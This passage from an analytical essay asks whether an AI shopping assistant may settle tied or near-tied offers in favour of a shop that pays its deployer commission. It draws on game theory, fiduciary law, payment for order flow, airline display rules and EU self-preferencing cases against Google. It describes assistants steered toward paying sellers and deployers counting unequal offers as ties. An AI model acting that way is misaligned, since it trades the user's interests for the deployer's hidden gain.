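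Favouritism can also save the buyer money. Mummalaneni (2026), in *Affirmative action as a cost cutting tool in procurement markets*, studied auctions in Virginia, where state agencies could award contracts to preferred vendors that had not made the lowest bid. Those vendors generally had higher costs, but the preference made them stronger competition for large, low-cost vendors, which had to cut prices to keep winning. Mummalaneni estimates that larger preferences would have saved the state money.

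Shop B might respond in the same way, which would reduce the users' loss or turn it into a gain. But the saving in Virginia came from favouring sellers with higher costs. If Inderst and Ottaviani are right that sellers with lower costs pay higher commissions, a deployer that follows commissions will tend to favour those sellers instead. Virginia's vendors also knew whether they were in the preferred group, whereas Shop B may not know that it has to beat Shop A by more than €0.50.

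### Why economic models assume a favourable tie-break

Some standard models in economics assume that a party with no preference between its options chooses the one the other side prefers. This assumption is common in *Stackelberg games*, in which a leader commits to a course of action and a follower observes it before responding.

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives a small example in which the leader chooses Up or Down and the follower chooses Left or Right. Each cell shows the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

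| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The leader may commit to a random mixture. If it plays Down with probability p, the follower expects a payoff of p from Right and 1 − p from Left, so it picks Right whenever p is above one half. The leader then expects 3(1 − p) + 2p = 3 − p, which is larger when p is smaller. Setting p at 0.51 gives 2.49, and 0.501 gives 2.499. For any p above one half, the leader could do slightly better by moving p closer to one half, so none of these commitments is the best.

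At exactly one half, the follower is indifferent. If it picks Right, the leader gets 2.5 and has a best commitment, but if it picks Left, the leader gets only 0.5 and no best commitment exists. Economists call the solution a *strong* Stackelberg equilibrium when they assume the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and a *weak* one when they assume it breaks ties against the leader.

The same assumption appears in Bayesian persuasion, the study of how one party can influence another by choosing what evidence to produce. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), a prosecutor designs an investigation and must report its result honestly to a judge, who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The prosecutor's best investigation implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each of these 60 defendants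 is exactly as likely to be guilty as innocent, and the judge convicts them all. Kamenica and Gentzkow explicitly assume that the indifferent judge does what the prosecutor prefers, and they note that this guarantees an optimal investigation exists.

The tie-breaking rule often makes little difference. If the judge acquitted when indifferent, the prosecutor could implicate 29 innocent defendants instead of 30. Guilt would then be slightly more likely than innocence, and the judge would convict 59 people. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that in almost all finite two-player games of this kind, the leader can get as close as it likes to the result it would get from favourable tie-breaking, however the follower breaks ties.

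In other cases the result depends on the assumption about ties. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) changes the example so that a judge who convicts can impose life imprisonment or the death penalty and is indifferent between them. The prosecutor values a life sentence at 1, acquittal at 0 and a death sentence at −1, and a quarter of defendants are guilty. If the judge breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour, the best investigation leads to a life sentence half the time and is worth 0.5 to the prosecutor. If the judge breaks them the other way, the same investigation is worth −0.5, and the prosecutor would do better not to investigate. Changing the evidence would not help, because the judge is indifferent between the two sentences whatever it shows.

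The way ties are broken may change the recommended plan even when it barely changes the achievable payoff. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that if the leader's payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, with probability one an optimal commitment that requires randomising leaves the follower with another equally good reply that is worse for the leader. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) extends the problem to near-ties. The follower may pick any reply within a small margin of its best, and the leader plans for whichever of these replies is worst for the leader. This margin resembles the assistant's tolerance, but here the leader treats it as a risk.

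These models assume a favourable tie-break to make the problem solvable and to give a benchmark. They contain no evidence about how indifferent people or programs behave, so they cannot show that an assistant will favour its deployer, or that it should. A deployer can, however, write the assumption into its software. A shop has to offer indifferent customers slightly more to be sure of the sale, but Shop A no longer needs to once the assistant's rule favours it.

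## Whether favouring a deployer in ties wrongs anyone

When two offers are exactly tied, a deployer can send the order to the shop that pays it without making the user worse off. The argument that this is permissible has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In a tie, the user gets an option no worse than any other.
2. No seller has a claim to be picked.
3. Taking a benefit that costs nobody anything is permissible.
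4. Therefore, favouring the deployer in ties is permissible.

Shop B loses a sale when the assistant buys from Shop A, so the third premise has to mean that nobody loses anything they had a claim to. The second premise is needed to show that Shop B had no claim to the sale. On this reading, the argument fits how people judge small everyday cases. If a neighbour does your shopping and collects the points on her own loyalty card, you probably won't feel wronged.

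Deployers can also argue that commissions help to pay for an assistant that users get free. PayTechLaw's *The PFOF ban comes into force* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at online brokers, which used payments from trading firms to offer share dealing at little or no charge. But commissions bring in money even when they don't decide ties. If the two earbud shops otherwise split a million orders evenly, Shop A's commissions come to €2.5 million when a coin toss settles ties and €3.25 million when the rule favours Shop A. Most of the income therefore doesn't depend on the rule, although Shop A might offer a smaller commission if paying it brought no extra orders.

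### Judging one's own case

The first premise is true by definition in an exact tie. In practice, the deployer usually decides which options count as tied, and it earns more if it counts more of them, so it has a conflict of interest. It can get the answer wrong without being dishonest. For example, an employee choosing between two defensible weights for sound quality may be swayed by knowing which one brings in more commission.

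A defender can reply that a judge with a stake may still be right. Two offers of the same earbuds on the same terms are tied no matter who says so, and anyone who sees both can check. This argument works for identical goods but is much less convincing for near-ties, where the user may get an option that is worse by as much as the tolerance and only the deployer knows how it scored them. In a hard comparison, such as the cabin by the lake and the flat in Rome, neither option is worse, but the user may have wanted to choose. The argument therefore covers fewer choices than a deployer's software is likely to count as ties.

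### Whether sellers have a claim

In John Broome's account of fairness, a claim is a reason to give someone a good that is owed to them, and fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. People with equal claims should get equal amounts. In a passage quoted in *Treating Broome Fairly*, he writes that this is perfectly fair "however large or small the amount may be". If a good can't be divided, as when two patients have equal claims to one kidney, Broome recommends a lottery, which gives each of them an equal chance instead of an equal share.

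*The equality of lotteries* (Saunders, 2008) defends lotteries after a public outcry over their use to allocate school places in Brighton and Hove, England. Saunders argues that a lottery between equal claims is better than an auction because it excludes unjust influences. A tie-break rule that follows commissions is close to an auction, since the sale goes to whichever shop pays the deployer most. Saunders adds that a purpose-built lottery can be better than a "natural" one if people suspect that the natural one is biased. The order of search results could be a natural lottery of this kind.

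But a shop, unlike a patient or a schoolchild, has no claim to be chosen. A shopper who buys from Shop A doesn't owe Shop B an explanation or a coin toss, and it is hard to see why an assistant acting for that shopper would owe Shop B more. If neither shop has a claim to the sale, Broome's account gives no reason to treat them equally. Applying it anyway has the odd result that the assistant would be perfectly fair to both shops if it bought from neither. *Fairness between competing claims* (Saunders, 2010) criticises Broome's view that fairness doesn't itself require anyone's claim to be satisfied.

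A seller can still acquire a claim. Suppose the deployer tells shops that it ranks them only on price and delivery, so Shop B pays for a faster courier. If commissions then decide every tie, Shop B can legitimately complain that the deployer broke its promise. Competition law may also give sellers rights against some very large platforms. Some ties are between people whose claims don't depend on any promise. For example, an assistant that helped a council allocate school places would wrong a child if it settled a tie in whatever way earned the deployer money.

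The second premise is therefore reasonable for ordinary shops that have been promised nothing, but it can't support a general rule about ties.

### Profits that cost the beneficiary nothing

The third premise conflicts with an old rule of English law. A *fiduciary*, such as a trustee, company director or solicitor, has undertaken to act for another person with single-minded loyalty. Fiduciaries must avoid situations where their own interests may conflict with their duty. They must also hand over any profit they make from their position, unless the person they act for has given fully informed consent to their keeping it.

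An early case is *Keech v Sandford* (1726). A trustee held a lease of the profits of a market on behalf of a child. Before the lease ran out, he asked the landlord to renew it for the child. The landlord refused because this kind of lease gave him no goods to seize if the rent went unpaid, and a child couldn't make a binding promise to pay. The trustee then took the new lease for himself.

The child seems to have lost nothing by this, since the landlord wouldn't have renewed the lease for the child. The judge, Lord King, did not accuse the trustee of fraud, but he held that the trustee should have let the lease run out. He ordered the trustee to transfer the lease to the child and to account for the profits made since the renewal.

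*Boardman v Phipps*, decided by the House of Lords in 1966, concerned two men who had arguably done a trust's beneficiaries a favour. The family trust owned 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in a struggling textile company. Thomas Boardman, the trust's solicitor, and Tom Phipps, one of the beneficiaries, attended the company's annual meeting on the trust's behalf. They left dissatisfied and thought the answer was to buy a controlling interest. Mr Fox, an accountant and one of the trustees, said he wouldn't consider the trust buying the shares "under any circumstances", so Boardman and Phipps bought 14,567 shares themselves. The trust kept its own shares and would benefit from any improvement in the company. Fox later testified that he had been "only too glad" to see friendly shareholders take over.

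Tom's brother John, another beneficiary, sued for his share of the profit and won. Boardman had learned about the company while acting for the trust, and the courts found that the trustees had not consented to the two men keeping the profit. One trustee's approval wasn't enough, and another trustee was over 80, had dementia and took no active part.

The UK Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025). Former directors had taken over a business opportunity that belonged to their company, and they asked the court to let fiduciaries keep profits that they would have made even without any breach of duty. The court refused, confirming that a fiduciary has to account for profits whether or not the principal suffered a loss or would have agreed if asked. The directors' net profit was $179 million, of which they could keep 25% for their work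 and skill.

If a deployer were a fiduciary, Shop A's €5 commission would belong to the user by default. Shop A would then be €5 cheaper than Shop B, so the two offers would no longer be tied. A deployer might object that Shop A would never have offered the money to the user. But the trustee in *Keech* had to give up the lease even though the landlord would not have granted it to the beneficiary.

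These cases don't prove that taking a harmless profit is morally wrong. The Victorian judge Lord Herschell, quoted by the UK Supreme Court, said he did not think the rule was "founded upon principles of morality". He based it on the danger that a fiduciary would be "swayed by interest rather than by duty". The rule prohibits even harmless profits because people are bad at resisting temptation and because courts would otherwise have to work out what would have happened if the fiduciary hadn't taken the profit. The Supreme Court noted that the fiduciary is likely to know more about that than the person suing.

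This reasoning applies well to ties. A single harmless commission may wrong nobody, but a general permission to take commissions in ties rewards the deployer for finding more ties, and users can't easily check whether it has found too many. A defender of the third premise can accept this and still deny that each user who got the right earbuds was wronged. The main reason for a strict rule would then be to prevent future harm.

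### Whether a deployer owes its users loyalty

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that companies behind AI assistants can owe their users fiduciary duties. Users can't inspect how a company trains or changes its assistant, and they come to rely on it over time. Lange thinks a fiduciary duty also requires the company to have undertaken to act in the user's interest, since employers control employees who depend on them without being their fiduciaries. He argues that a company can do this through design. When it builds an assistant to give advice or support, it presents the assistant as acting for the user and invites the user's trust.

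The strength of the undertaking depends on what the company built the assistant for, how much it invites the user to disclose, and how long it expects the relationship to last. Lange thinks all three strengthen the undertaking when someone uses a general-purpose assistant for months, gives it custom instructions and trusts it with personal information. The case is much weaker for a single-session tool. He writes mostly about developers but says the duties fall on whoever has the relevant control, which for a tie-break rule is often the deployer.

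On this view, a company can breach its duty without harming anyone. Lange's example is a trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture from which she personally profits. She is in breach even if the venture succeeds, because the conflict affects the basis of her decision. Lange says a company must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict so that it doesn't affect judgement, and if that fails, it must stop the activity.

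Lange is mainly concerned with assistants that companies train to keep users engaged, where he thinks the company's interest is hard to separate from the training itself. Commissions are easier to deal with, because the deployer could stop taking them or withhold data on who pays them from the part of the system that compares offers.

The implications of his account for an exact tie are less clear. Lange also says that loyalty permits commercial considerations and forbids acting on them only where this trades the user's interests against the company's. Buying identical earbuds from Shop A doesn't sacrifice the user's interests. The deployer therefore has a good case that it has been loyal if someone without a stake has already established that the offers are tied. But if the deployer established the tie itself, its conflict of interest may have affected that judgement, and Lange's example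 of the trustee becomes a much closer comparison.

Many people would object that an assistant's provider is an ordinary business and that customers know it wants to make money. The UK Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about car dealers in *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025). The dealers arranged loans for their customers and took commissions from the lenders without fully disclosing them. The court held that the dealers did not owe their customers fiduciary loyalty, because everyone involved was pursuing their own interests and a dealer who offered to find a suitable loan was still trying to make a profitable sale.

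A shop's own assistant looks a lot like the car dealer, but an independent assistant differs in two ways that could matter. First, its user may not know that its provider gains more from one shop than from another, whereas the dealer's interest in selling the car was obvious, and the court relied partly on that. Second, an assistant that completes a purchase is spending the user's money, whereas the dealer had no authority to make a contract for the customer.

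The deployer's terms of service might say that the deployer acts only for itself. The court said that judges must consider a contract's terms carefully when deciding whether a business has undertaken to be loyal. Lange, by contrast, says fiduciary law typically enforces an undertaking even when the contract denies it. Neither *Hopcraft* nor *Rukhadze* concerned software, so they leave the status of a shopping agent open.

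A company can also treat a customer unfairly without being a fiduciary. One of the car buyers, Mr Johnson, still won under consumer credit law. The commission on his loan was 25% of the amount he borrowed and 55% of the total charge for credit. His documents said that the dealer worked with a "select panel of lenders", but one lender had the right of first refusal. The UK Supreme Court found the relationship between lender and borrower unfair and awarded him the commission with interest.

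### What disclosure and consent can fix

If the deployer tells users that Shop A pays it and that the payment decides ties, the deployer is no longer a hidden principal. Users who care can shop elsewhere, and those who like a free assistant can keep using it. Under the profit rule, fully informed consent would let the deployer keep its commission.

The standard for such consent is high. Under *Rukhadze*, someone who knows about a fiduciary's profit hasn't necessarily agreed that the fiduciary may keep it. A line in the terms of service saying the company "may earn a commission" would resemble the partial disclosure that some car buyers received. Mr Johnson hadn't read his documents, but the court doubted how far a lender could expect an unsophisticated customer to read and understand them, and noted that nothing drew attention to the important parts.

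To give informed consent to a tie-break rule, a user would need to know at least that commissions decide ties and how large a difference the deployer ignores. Most people would understand what they were agreeing to if the deployer said, "We buy from shops that pay us when their offer is within 50 cents of the best one." But they still couldn't check that the deployer sticks to 50 cents, or that it counts slow delivery as a difference. A deployer that discloses its rule is no longer hiding its interest, but it still has a reason to treat unequal offers as ties. Users also can't consent on behalf of a seller that the deployer has misled.

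### Payment for order flow

Financial regulators have argued about a similar tie-break for decades. When someone buys shares through an online broker, the broker chooses where to send the order. It may choose a trading firm that fills the order itself and pays the broker for the business, a practice called *payment for order flow*.

Suppose the highest bid for a share on any US exchange is $258.80 and the lowest offer to sell is $258.90, a spread of 10 cents. Several venues offer the share at $258.90, so a buyer appears to have several equally good options. The buyer's broker picks the trading firm that pays the broker. That firm must match the best displayed price and may beat it. If it sells at $258.87, the saving of 3 cents is called *price improvement*. Venues that show the same price can therefore give customers different results.

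US brokers have a duty of *best execution*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, describes this as seeking "the most favorable terms reasonably available under the circumstances". FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, requires brokers to review the quality of their executions regularly and, if they find material differences, to change their routing or justify keeping it. In 2020 the SEC sanctioned the broker Robinhood, partly because it took high payments relative to the price improvement its customers received. Because the duty concerns the terms the customer gets, it doesn't stop a broker choosing between two venues that really would give the same result from picking the one that pays it.

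#### What customers actually paid

In *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades* (2025), Schwarz, Barber and colleagues tested whether different brokers get the same prices. They opened six accounts at five brokers and placed 85,000 simultaneous market orders, which are orders to trade immediately at the available price. The orders totalled $16 million, and most were for about $100. The researchers randomised the sequence in which the brokers received each trade and usually sold the shares about half an hour after buying them.

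These are the average results for each account, from a 2024 presentation by Schwarz and colleagues. A price improvement of 50% of the spread means trading halfway between the two displayed prices. The last column is the cost of buying and then selling, excluding commissions.

| Account | Payment to broker, cents per share | Price improvement, cents per share | Price improvement, % of spread | Cost of buying and selling |
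|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD Ameritrade | 0.099 | 7.84 | 47.2% | 0.07% |
| E*Trade | 0.180 | 5.60 | 36.1% | 0.20% |
| Fidelity | 0 | 6.54 | 35.8% | 0.23% |
| Robinhood | 0.215 | 4.44 | 26.8% | 0.31% |
| Interactive Brokers Lite | Not available | 3.56 | 19.5% | 0.44% |
| Interactive Brokers Pro | 0 | 2.78 | 18.8% | 0.46% |

The payments don't explain the differences in price. The account with the worst prices was at a broker that received no payment, while the account with the best prices was at one that did. Robinhood received about 0.12 cents more per share than TD Ameritrade, but its customers got 3.4 cents less price improvement, almost 30 times the difference in payment. The choice of trading firm doesn't explain the difference between these two brokers either. When both sent an order to the same firm, TD Ameritrade's price was better by 22.5% of the spread, the same gap as when they used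 different firms.

Schwarz and colleagues found suggestive evidence that trading firms offer better prices to brokers whose customers are more profitable to trade with. This is good evidence against the claim that payment for orders is the main reason some customers get worse prices. The results don't show what prices any of these brokers would have obtained if nobody had paid, because the experiment compared different brokers and did not change the payments.

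Payments could also affect the prices everyone sees. The presentation cites a theoretical model by Parlour and Rajan (2003) in which payment for order flow widens spreads by more than the payments, and an experiment by Bloomfield and O'Hara (1997) in which spreads widened as more orders went to preferred dealers. If this happens in real markets, customers pay more even when their broker's chosen venue matches the best displayed price.

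The experiment also shows how hard it can be to verify a tie. The trading firms' public reports average results across brokers and leave out small orders, so customers can't use them to tell which broker gets the best prices. The researchers had to spend their own money to find out. Schwarz told the Olin Blog, published by Washington University's business school, that costs differ enormously between brokers and that "nobody knows it".

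#### Two regulatory answers

The United States still allows payment for order flow and relies on brokers' duty of best execution to protect customers. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew *Regulation Best Execution*, its own proposed best-execution rule. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), the SEC withdrew 13 other proposals at the same time, including one on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use AI. A year later the SEC proposed repealing the rule that prevents trades at worse prices than the best one displayed elsewhere. Jones Day's *From Rigid Routing to Best Execution* (2026) explains that the SEC would rely instead on competition and brokers' existing duty.

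The European Union's ban on the payments took effect in March 2024, but Germany used a temporary exemption for its domestic market, which expired on 30 June 2026. PayTechLaw reports that EU lawmakers considered the conflict of interest impossible to resolve. The ban applies even when customers choose the venue themselves, so a customer's consent doesn't make the payment lawful. Venues may still give rebates on their fees under strict conditions. One condition, according to A&O Shearman's *PFOF is gone, the conflict of interest isn't*, is that the whole benefit must go to the client. The profit rule in *Keech* has a similar effect.

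In July 2026, BaFin, the German financial regulator, rejected several ways around the ban. In one, the trading firm pays the money into the customer's account, and it then goes to the broker on the customer's behalf. In another, a trading venue in the same group as the broker charges unusually high fees, and the profits flow back to the broker.

*Banning payment for order flow is an EU blunder* (2026), an opinion piece in City AM, argues that trading firms compete for these orders and often give investors slightly better prices than exchanges do. It adds that Britain's regulator, which banned the practice more than a decade ago, is reviewing its position.

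The German ban also tests the free-service defence in practice. Trade Republic, a large German online broker, now says that it compares live prices across exchanges and fills each order at the best price. Finance Magnates' *Trade Republic Rebuilds Trade Execution as EU Payment-for-Order-Flow Ban Takes Hold* reports that customers pay €1 per order, or €2 if they want to choose the exchange. Share dealing at Trade Republic has therefore stayed cheap without the payments, although smaller brokers may find it harder to replace the income.

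The ban covers payments from outside firms, so a broker may still fill orders itself and earn money from the trade. BaFin generally accepts this because the broker takes the trading risk and must meet the rules on price and best execution. But the broker then has a reason to favour its own offer over an equally good one from someone else.

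## Rules against favouritism in airline displays, search engines and marketplaces

In the early 1980s, airlines could favour their own flights over equally good ones, just as a broker can favour its own offer. Travel agents looked up flights on a *computer reservations system*, a terminal linked to a database of many airlines' schedules and fares. American Airlines owned one of these systems, Sabre, and United Airlines owned another, Apollo. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004), airlines then relied heavily on travel agencies to sell their tickets, and each agency mostly used a single system. An airline that owned a system could therefore influence which flights many of its rivals' potential customers heard about first.

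According to widely repeated figures attributed to American Airlines' research in 1981, travel agents made over half of their bookings from the first line of the display and 92% from the first screen. An agent with a customer on the phone had little reason to keep looking once a suitable flight had appeared. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that preferential display, and the sales it brought, was the competitive reason for building the system.

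### How an owner could move its flights up

The systems ranked flights by formula. Suppose a formula gives each flight one point for every minute between its departure and the requested departure time, plus one point for every minute of the journey. The flight with the fewest points goes first. A passenger wants to leave at 9:00, and three airlines have a non-stop flight.

| Flight | Departs | Journey, minutes | Points | Points with 15 added for rivals | Points with journey time counted four times |
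|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival X | 9:05 | 155 | 160 | 175 | 625 |
| Rival Y | 9:10 | 155 | 165 | 180 | 630 |
| System's owner | 9:20 | 150 | 170 | 170 | 620 |

The plain formula ranks the owner's flight last. Adding a 15-point penalty to every other airline's flights moves it to first. This is an *identity-based criterion*, because the penalty depends on who operates the flight. If the owner's flight were an hour worse than its rivals, it would still rank below them, so a small penalty mainly changes the order of flights that are nearly tied.

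The last column shows the same result without mentioning any airline. Passengers care about journey time, and the formula treats every flight alike. But an owner that knows its aircraft are slightly faster can choose the weight on journey time with that in mind, as the deployer in the earbuds example could choose the weight on sound.

Some criteria are more closely tied to the supplier. A passenger who changes planes can stay with the same airline, which the industry calls an *on-line connection*, or switch to another, an *interline connection*. A large airline with many routes can offer plenty of on-line connections, while a small one often depends on interline ones. A formula that penalises a change of airline therefore moves small airlines down the screen. The penalty also reflects quality, since a single airline may find it easier to look after a bag or rebook someone who misses the second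 flight. It is both a *proxy criterion* and a quality measure, so a regulator who bans it removes useful information from the ranking.

### The US ban on identity-based ranking

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, adopted rules against biased displays in 1984. A federal appeals court upheld them the next year, and the Department of Transportation readopted them with changes in 1992. In their final form, the rules barred reservation systems from ranking flights by "any factors directly or indirectly relating to carrier identity". The 15-point penalty would have broken this rule.

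A system's owner could choose its service criteria as long as the system applied them consistently to all airlines and all markets. If the criteria could have varied by market, an airline that owned a system could have given non-stop flights a large bonus in cities where it flew most of them and a small one everywhere else. Under the rule, the owner could still choose the single set of weights that suited it best overall.

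Disclosure made favouritism harder to hide. Anyone who asked could get a reservation system's ranking criteria, the weight of each one and the specifications programmers had used to build the algorithm. A rival airline could use this information to recalculate the order of flights on its own routes. It could see that journey time counted four times as much as departure time, but not why the system's owner had chosen that weight.

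The rules also addressed some proxies by name. Systems had to use the same criteria for on-line and interline connections, without preferring on-line ones. They had to display each flight's punctuality record when an airline supplied it, but could not rank flights by it. Any other proxy was covered only by the word "indirectly", and the rules did not specify how closely a factor could track an airline before it counted as indirect. Journey time tracks the airline a little in the example above, but the rules specifically allowed systems to rank by it.

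A system's owner could also favour itself through the choice of connecting airports. There are far more ways to connect two cities than any screen can show, so a system first had to choose which airports to consider for a change of planes. If it left out a rival's main airport, it excluded most of that rival's connections before the ranking began. The rules required systems to choose these airports by service criteria unrelated to airline identity. Systems generally had to use at least fifteen airports for each pair of cities, if that many met the criteria, and each airline could request up to five.

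Airlines were also not allowed to induce, or try to induce, a system to create a display that broke these rules, so an airline that owned no system could not simply buy the same advantage.

### From a ban to a notice

By 2004 no US airline owned or controlled any of the four reservation systems in the country, and airlines were selling more tickets on their own websites. The US Department of Transportation said that airlines' control of the systems had always been the main basis for the rules. It let most of the rules expire in January 2004 but kept the ban on biased displays until 31 July to give the industry time to prepare.

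The regulator warned that systems could well start to skew their rankings and mislead travel agents if the ban ended at once. It found no likelihood that they would use their market power to distort competition between airlines, "except potentially through the sale of bias". An independent system has no flights of its own to favour, but an airline can pay it for the first line of the display. The regulator kept its general power to act against unfair and deceptive practices and relied on that.

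A specific rule returned in November 2016, in a weaker form, in *Electronic Airline Information Systems* (2016), part of the eCFR, the continuously updated online version of US federal regulations. It covers any airline or ticket agent that runs a system combining several airlines' flights, including websites for the public. The operator may favour an airline because of its identity if it discloses, at the top of each page of results, that the flights are not in neutral order and that certain airlines get preferential treatment. It doesn't have to name those airlines or disclose whether they paid.

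The same rule also requires the flights that best satisfy the user's chosen criteria to rank above the others, even when the system has disclosed a preference for another airline. Someone who sorts by lowest fare should therefore see the cheapest flight first, whichever airline has paid. If two flights cost the same, the system can put the paying airline's flight first as long as it displays the notice. Together with the disclosure requirement, this comes close to allowing commercial preferences only as tie-breakers. The limit is weaker when the user chooses no criteria, because the system may then set its own defaults as long as they are not deceptive.

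### The European code and flights that tie

The European Union has kept its ban. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 80/2009* (2009), which replaced a 1989 code, requires reservation systems to give travel agents a neutral main display. In almost the same words as the old American rule, it forbids ranking criteria based on "any factor directly or indirectly relating to carrier identity".

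An annex goes further and fixes the order. The travel agent can have flights ranked by fare, or listed with non-stop flights first, by departure time, and then all other options by total journey time. The owner of a system therefore has no weights to adjust. The second ordering would list the flights in the table as Rival X, Rival Y and the owner, because they leave at 9:05, 9:10 and 9:20.

The annex does not specify how to order two flights that both cost €120, or two non-stop flights that both leave at 9:05. The general ban on identity-based criteria, which covers more than favouring an owner, still applies to that choice. Alphabetical order seems to conflict with the ban, because an airline's name is part of its identity and Aegean would beat Vueling in every tie. Listing flights in the order their data arrived could favour an airline with a faster connection to the system, although the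 code requires systems to load every airline's data with equal care and timeliness. A random order would fit the wording better, as would ordering by a second fact about the flights, such as journey time when fares are equal.

*Code-share* agreements create some ties. Under these agreements, two airlines sell seats on the same aircraft, and each may list the flight under its own code, so one flight can take up two lines of the screen. If the fares match, the two listings offer a passenger the same seat under different names.

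Enforcement focuses more on ownership than on ranking. Systems must publicly disclose any stake an airline holds in them and submit an independent audit of their ownership and governance every four years. The European Commission enforces the code and can order other audits and impose fines of up to 10% of turnover. The code exempts an airline's own website if it is clearly labelled as the airline's. This is like the earlier example of an assistant on Shop A's website that openly buys only from Shop A.

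### Google Shopping

Airline reservation screens show flights in a single list, but a search engine can favour its own service by showing it in a different format from its rivals. This was central to the first large case against Google. In June 2017 the European Commission fined the company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in 13 countries. Google showed product offers from that service in a box with pictures at or near the top of the page. Rival comparison sites appeared only as ordinary links, and Google's ranking algorithms tended to push them down, so that even the highest-ranked rival appeared on the fourth page on average. The Commission found that the ten ordinary results on the first page received about 95% of all clicks on such results, a share close to the one reported for the first screen of flights.

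Google appealed twice. In 2021, the General Court upheld the fine but annulled the findings about effects on the market for general search, as opposed to price comparison. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed Google's second appeal in September 2024. Its judgment, which also describes the earlier ruling, is available on BAILII, a free online library of court decisions.

The Court said that a dominant company doesn't, as a general rule, break competition law merely by treating its own products better than its rivals'. Whether it does depends on the circumstances. In this case, comparison sites depended on Google for a large share of their visitors and could not easily replace them, and users tended to click on the first few results. Google had also given its own service a better position while demoting others.

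A case against a dominant company that favoured itself only in exact ties would be harder to make. The Commission would have to show that the practice could harm competition, which would depend on how many ties there were and how much rivals relied on them. The argument that users were harmed would be weak, since each got an option as good as any other.

### The Digital Markets Act decision

The Digital Markets Act, an EU law that began to apply to Google in March 2024, removes much of this burden of proof. It applies to *gatekeepers*, very large platforms that the Commission has designated because businesses depend on them to reach customers. A gatekeeper may not treat its own services more favourably in ranking than similar services from others, and its ranking conditions must be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory. *Google fined*, a commentary by the law firm Houthoff, explains that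 the Commission no longer has to prove that a company is dominant or has abused its position, because the designation is enough.

On 23 July 2026 the Commission found that Google had broken this rule and fined its parent company, Alphabet, €460 million. The decision, the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026), finds that Google Search favours Alphabet's own services for shopping, flights, trains, hotels, local places, translation, sports results and games. The marketing publication PPC Land describes the reasoning, which rests on a three-part test:

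1. Alphabet offers a service that is distinct from its search engine and appears in or beside the search results.
2. Other companies offer similar services that also appear there.
3. Alphabet treats its own service more favourably.

One of the services is a solitaire game that Google wrote itself and shows, ready to play, to anyone who searches for "play solitaire". The Commission treats it as a distinct service because playing a game isn't searching the web. Other websites offer solitaire, and for a person who wants a quick game, one free version may be as good as another. This is probably the closest example in the decision to a true tie, and Google still broke the rule by making its own version more prominent.

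For hotels and shopping, a group of results counts as a distinct service when users can filter and compare offers on the results page with a view to buying. The source of the information can also make results a distinct service. The Commission did not regard Google's sports results as the product of a search of all websites, because they rely mainly on data licensed from a specific group of suppliers.

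#### What counts as similar

Alphabet argued that another company's service is similar only if users see it as an alternative. The Commission rejected this and compared what the services do. Under this approach, two hotel-comparison services that let people search by date and price are similar even if few travellers would switch between them.

This standard is much looser than requiring a tie, because similar services can differ a great deal in quality. Google still doesn't have to rank a poor service as high as a good one. In the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), which also announced a separate fine over Google's app store, Commissioner Teresa Ribera said that the best products should succeed because they are better. That principle can't settle which of two equally good services should rank higher, but the law still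 bars Google from favouring one because it owns it.

#### Equal treatment inside the box

The Commission read "ranking" to cover every form of relative prominence, including a service's position, its pictures, the amount of information shown, how often the service appears and what users can do with it on the page.

Rival comparison services can now bid for places in Google's product box, in the same auctions as Google Shopping. But the Commission concluded that the box is a comparison service run by Google. It held that requiring rivals, without justification, to become Google's business partners to get equal prominence is not equal treatment, because it makes them suppliers of a Google service. Merchants can't bid directly and have to go through a comparison service.

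The same reasoning could apply to an assistant that tosses a fair coin between tied shops. If the toss includes only shops with a contract, a fair coin doesn't help the others. Airports missing from a reservations system affected airlines in a similar way.

#### No proof of harm

Alphabet objected that the Commission had produced no evidence of harm to users, suppliers or rival services. According to PPC Land, the Commission answered that it had no duty to investigate harm when judging how serious the breach was. It added that losing prominence may in itself be bad for companies. Crofts (2026), in *Google failed in pursuit of fine reduction in EU self-preferencing sanction*, reports that the regulators nevertheless called the conduct harmful, serious and at least negligent.

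This is probably the most important difference from the Google Shopping case for anyone concerned with ties. A rule that required proof of loss to users could not cover exact ties, and applying it to near-ties would mean measuring losses of a few cents. The disadvantage of not requiring proof is that the Commission can prohibit a design without finding out whether users liked it.

In *Our statement on the European Commission's Search & Play Digital Markets Act*, Walker writes for Google that compliance means removing instant prices and direct availability for hotels, flights and restaurants, which he calls "product degradation". Google has an obvious interest in this argument, but travellers do lose something if they have to open three websites to see prices that used to appear at once. The Commission's decision lets Google choose how to comply. Google can either give similar services the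 same prominence or take the prominence away from its own. Users would lose these features only if Google chose the second option or found no workable way to carry out the first.

#### Compliance and appeal

The fine was about 0.13% of Alphabet's worldwide turnover, against a legal maximum of 10%. Continued non-compliance could cost far more. If it adopts a new decision, the Commission can impose further penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €49 million a day on Alphabet's 2025 figures.

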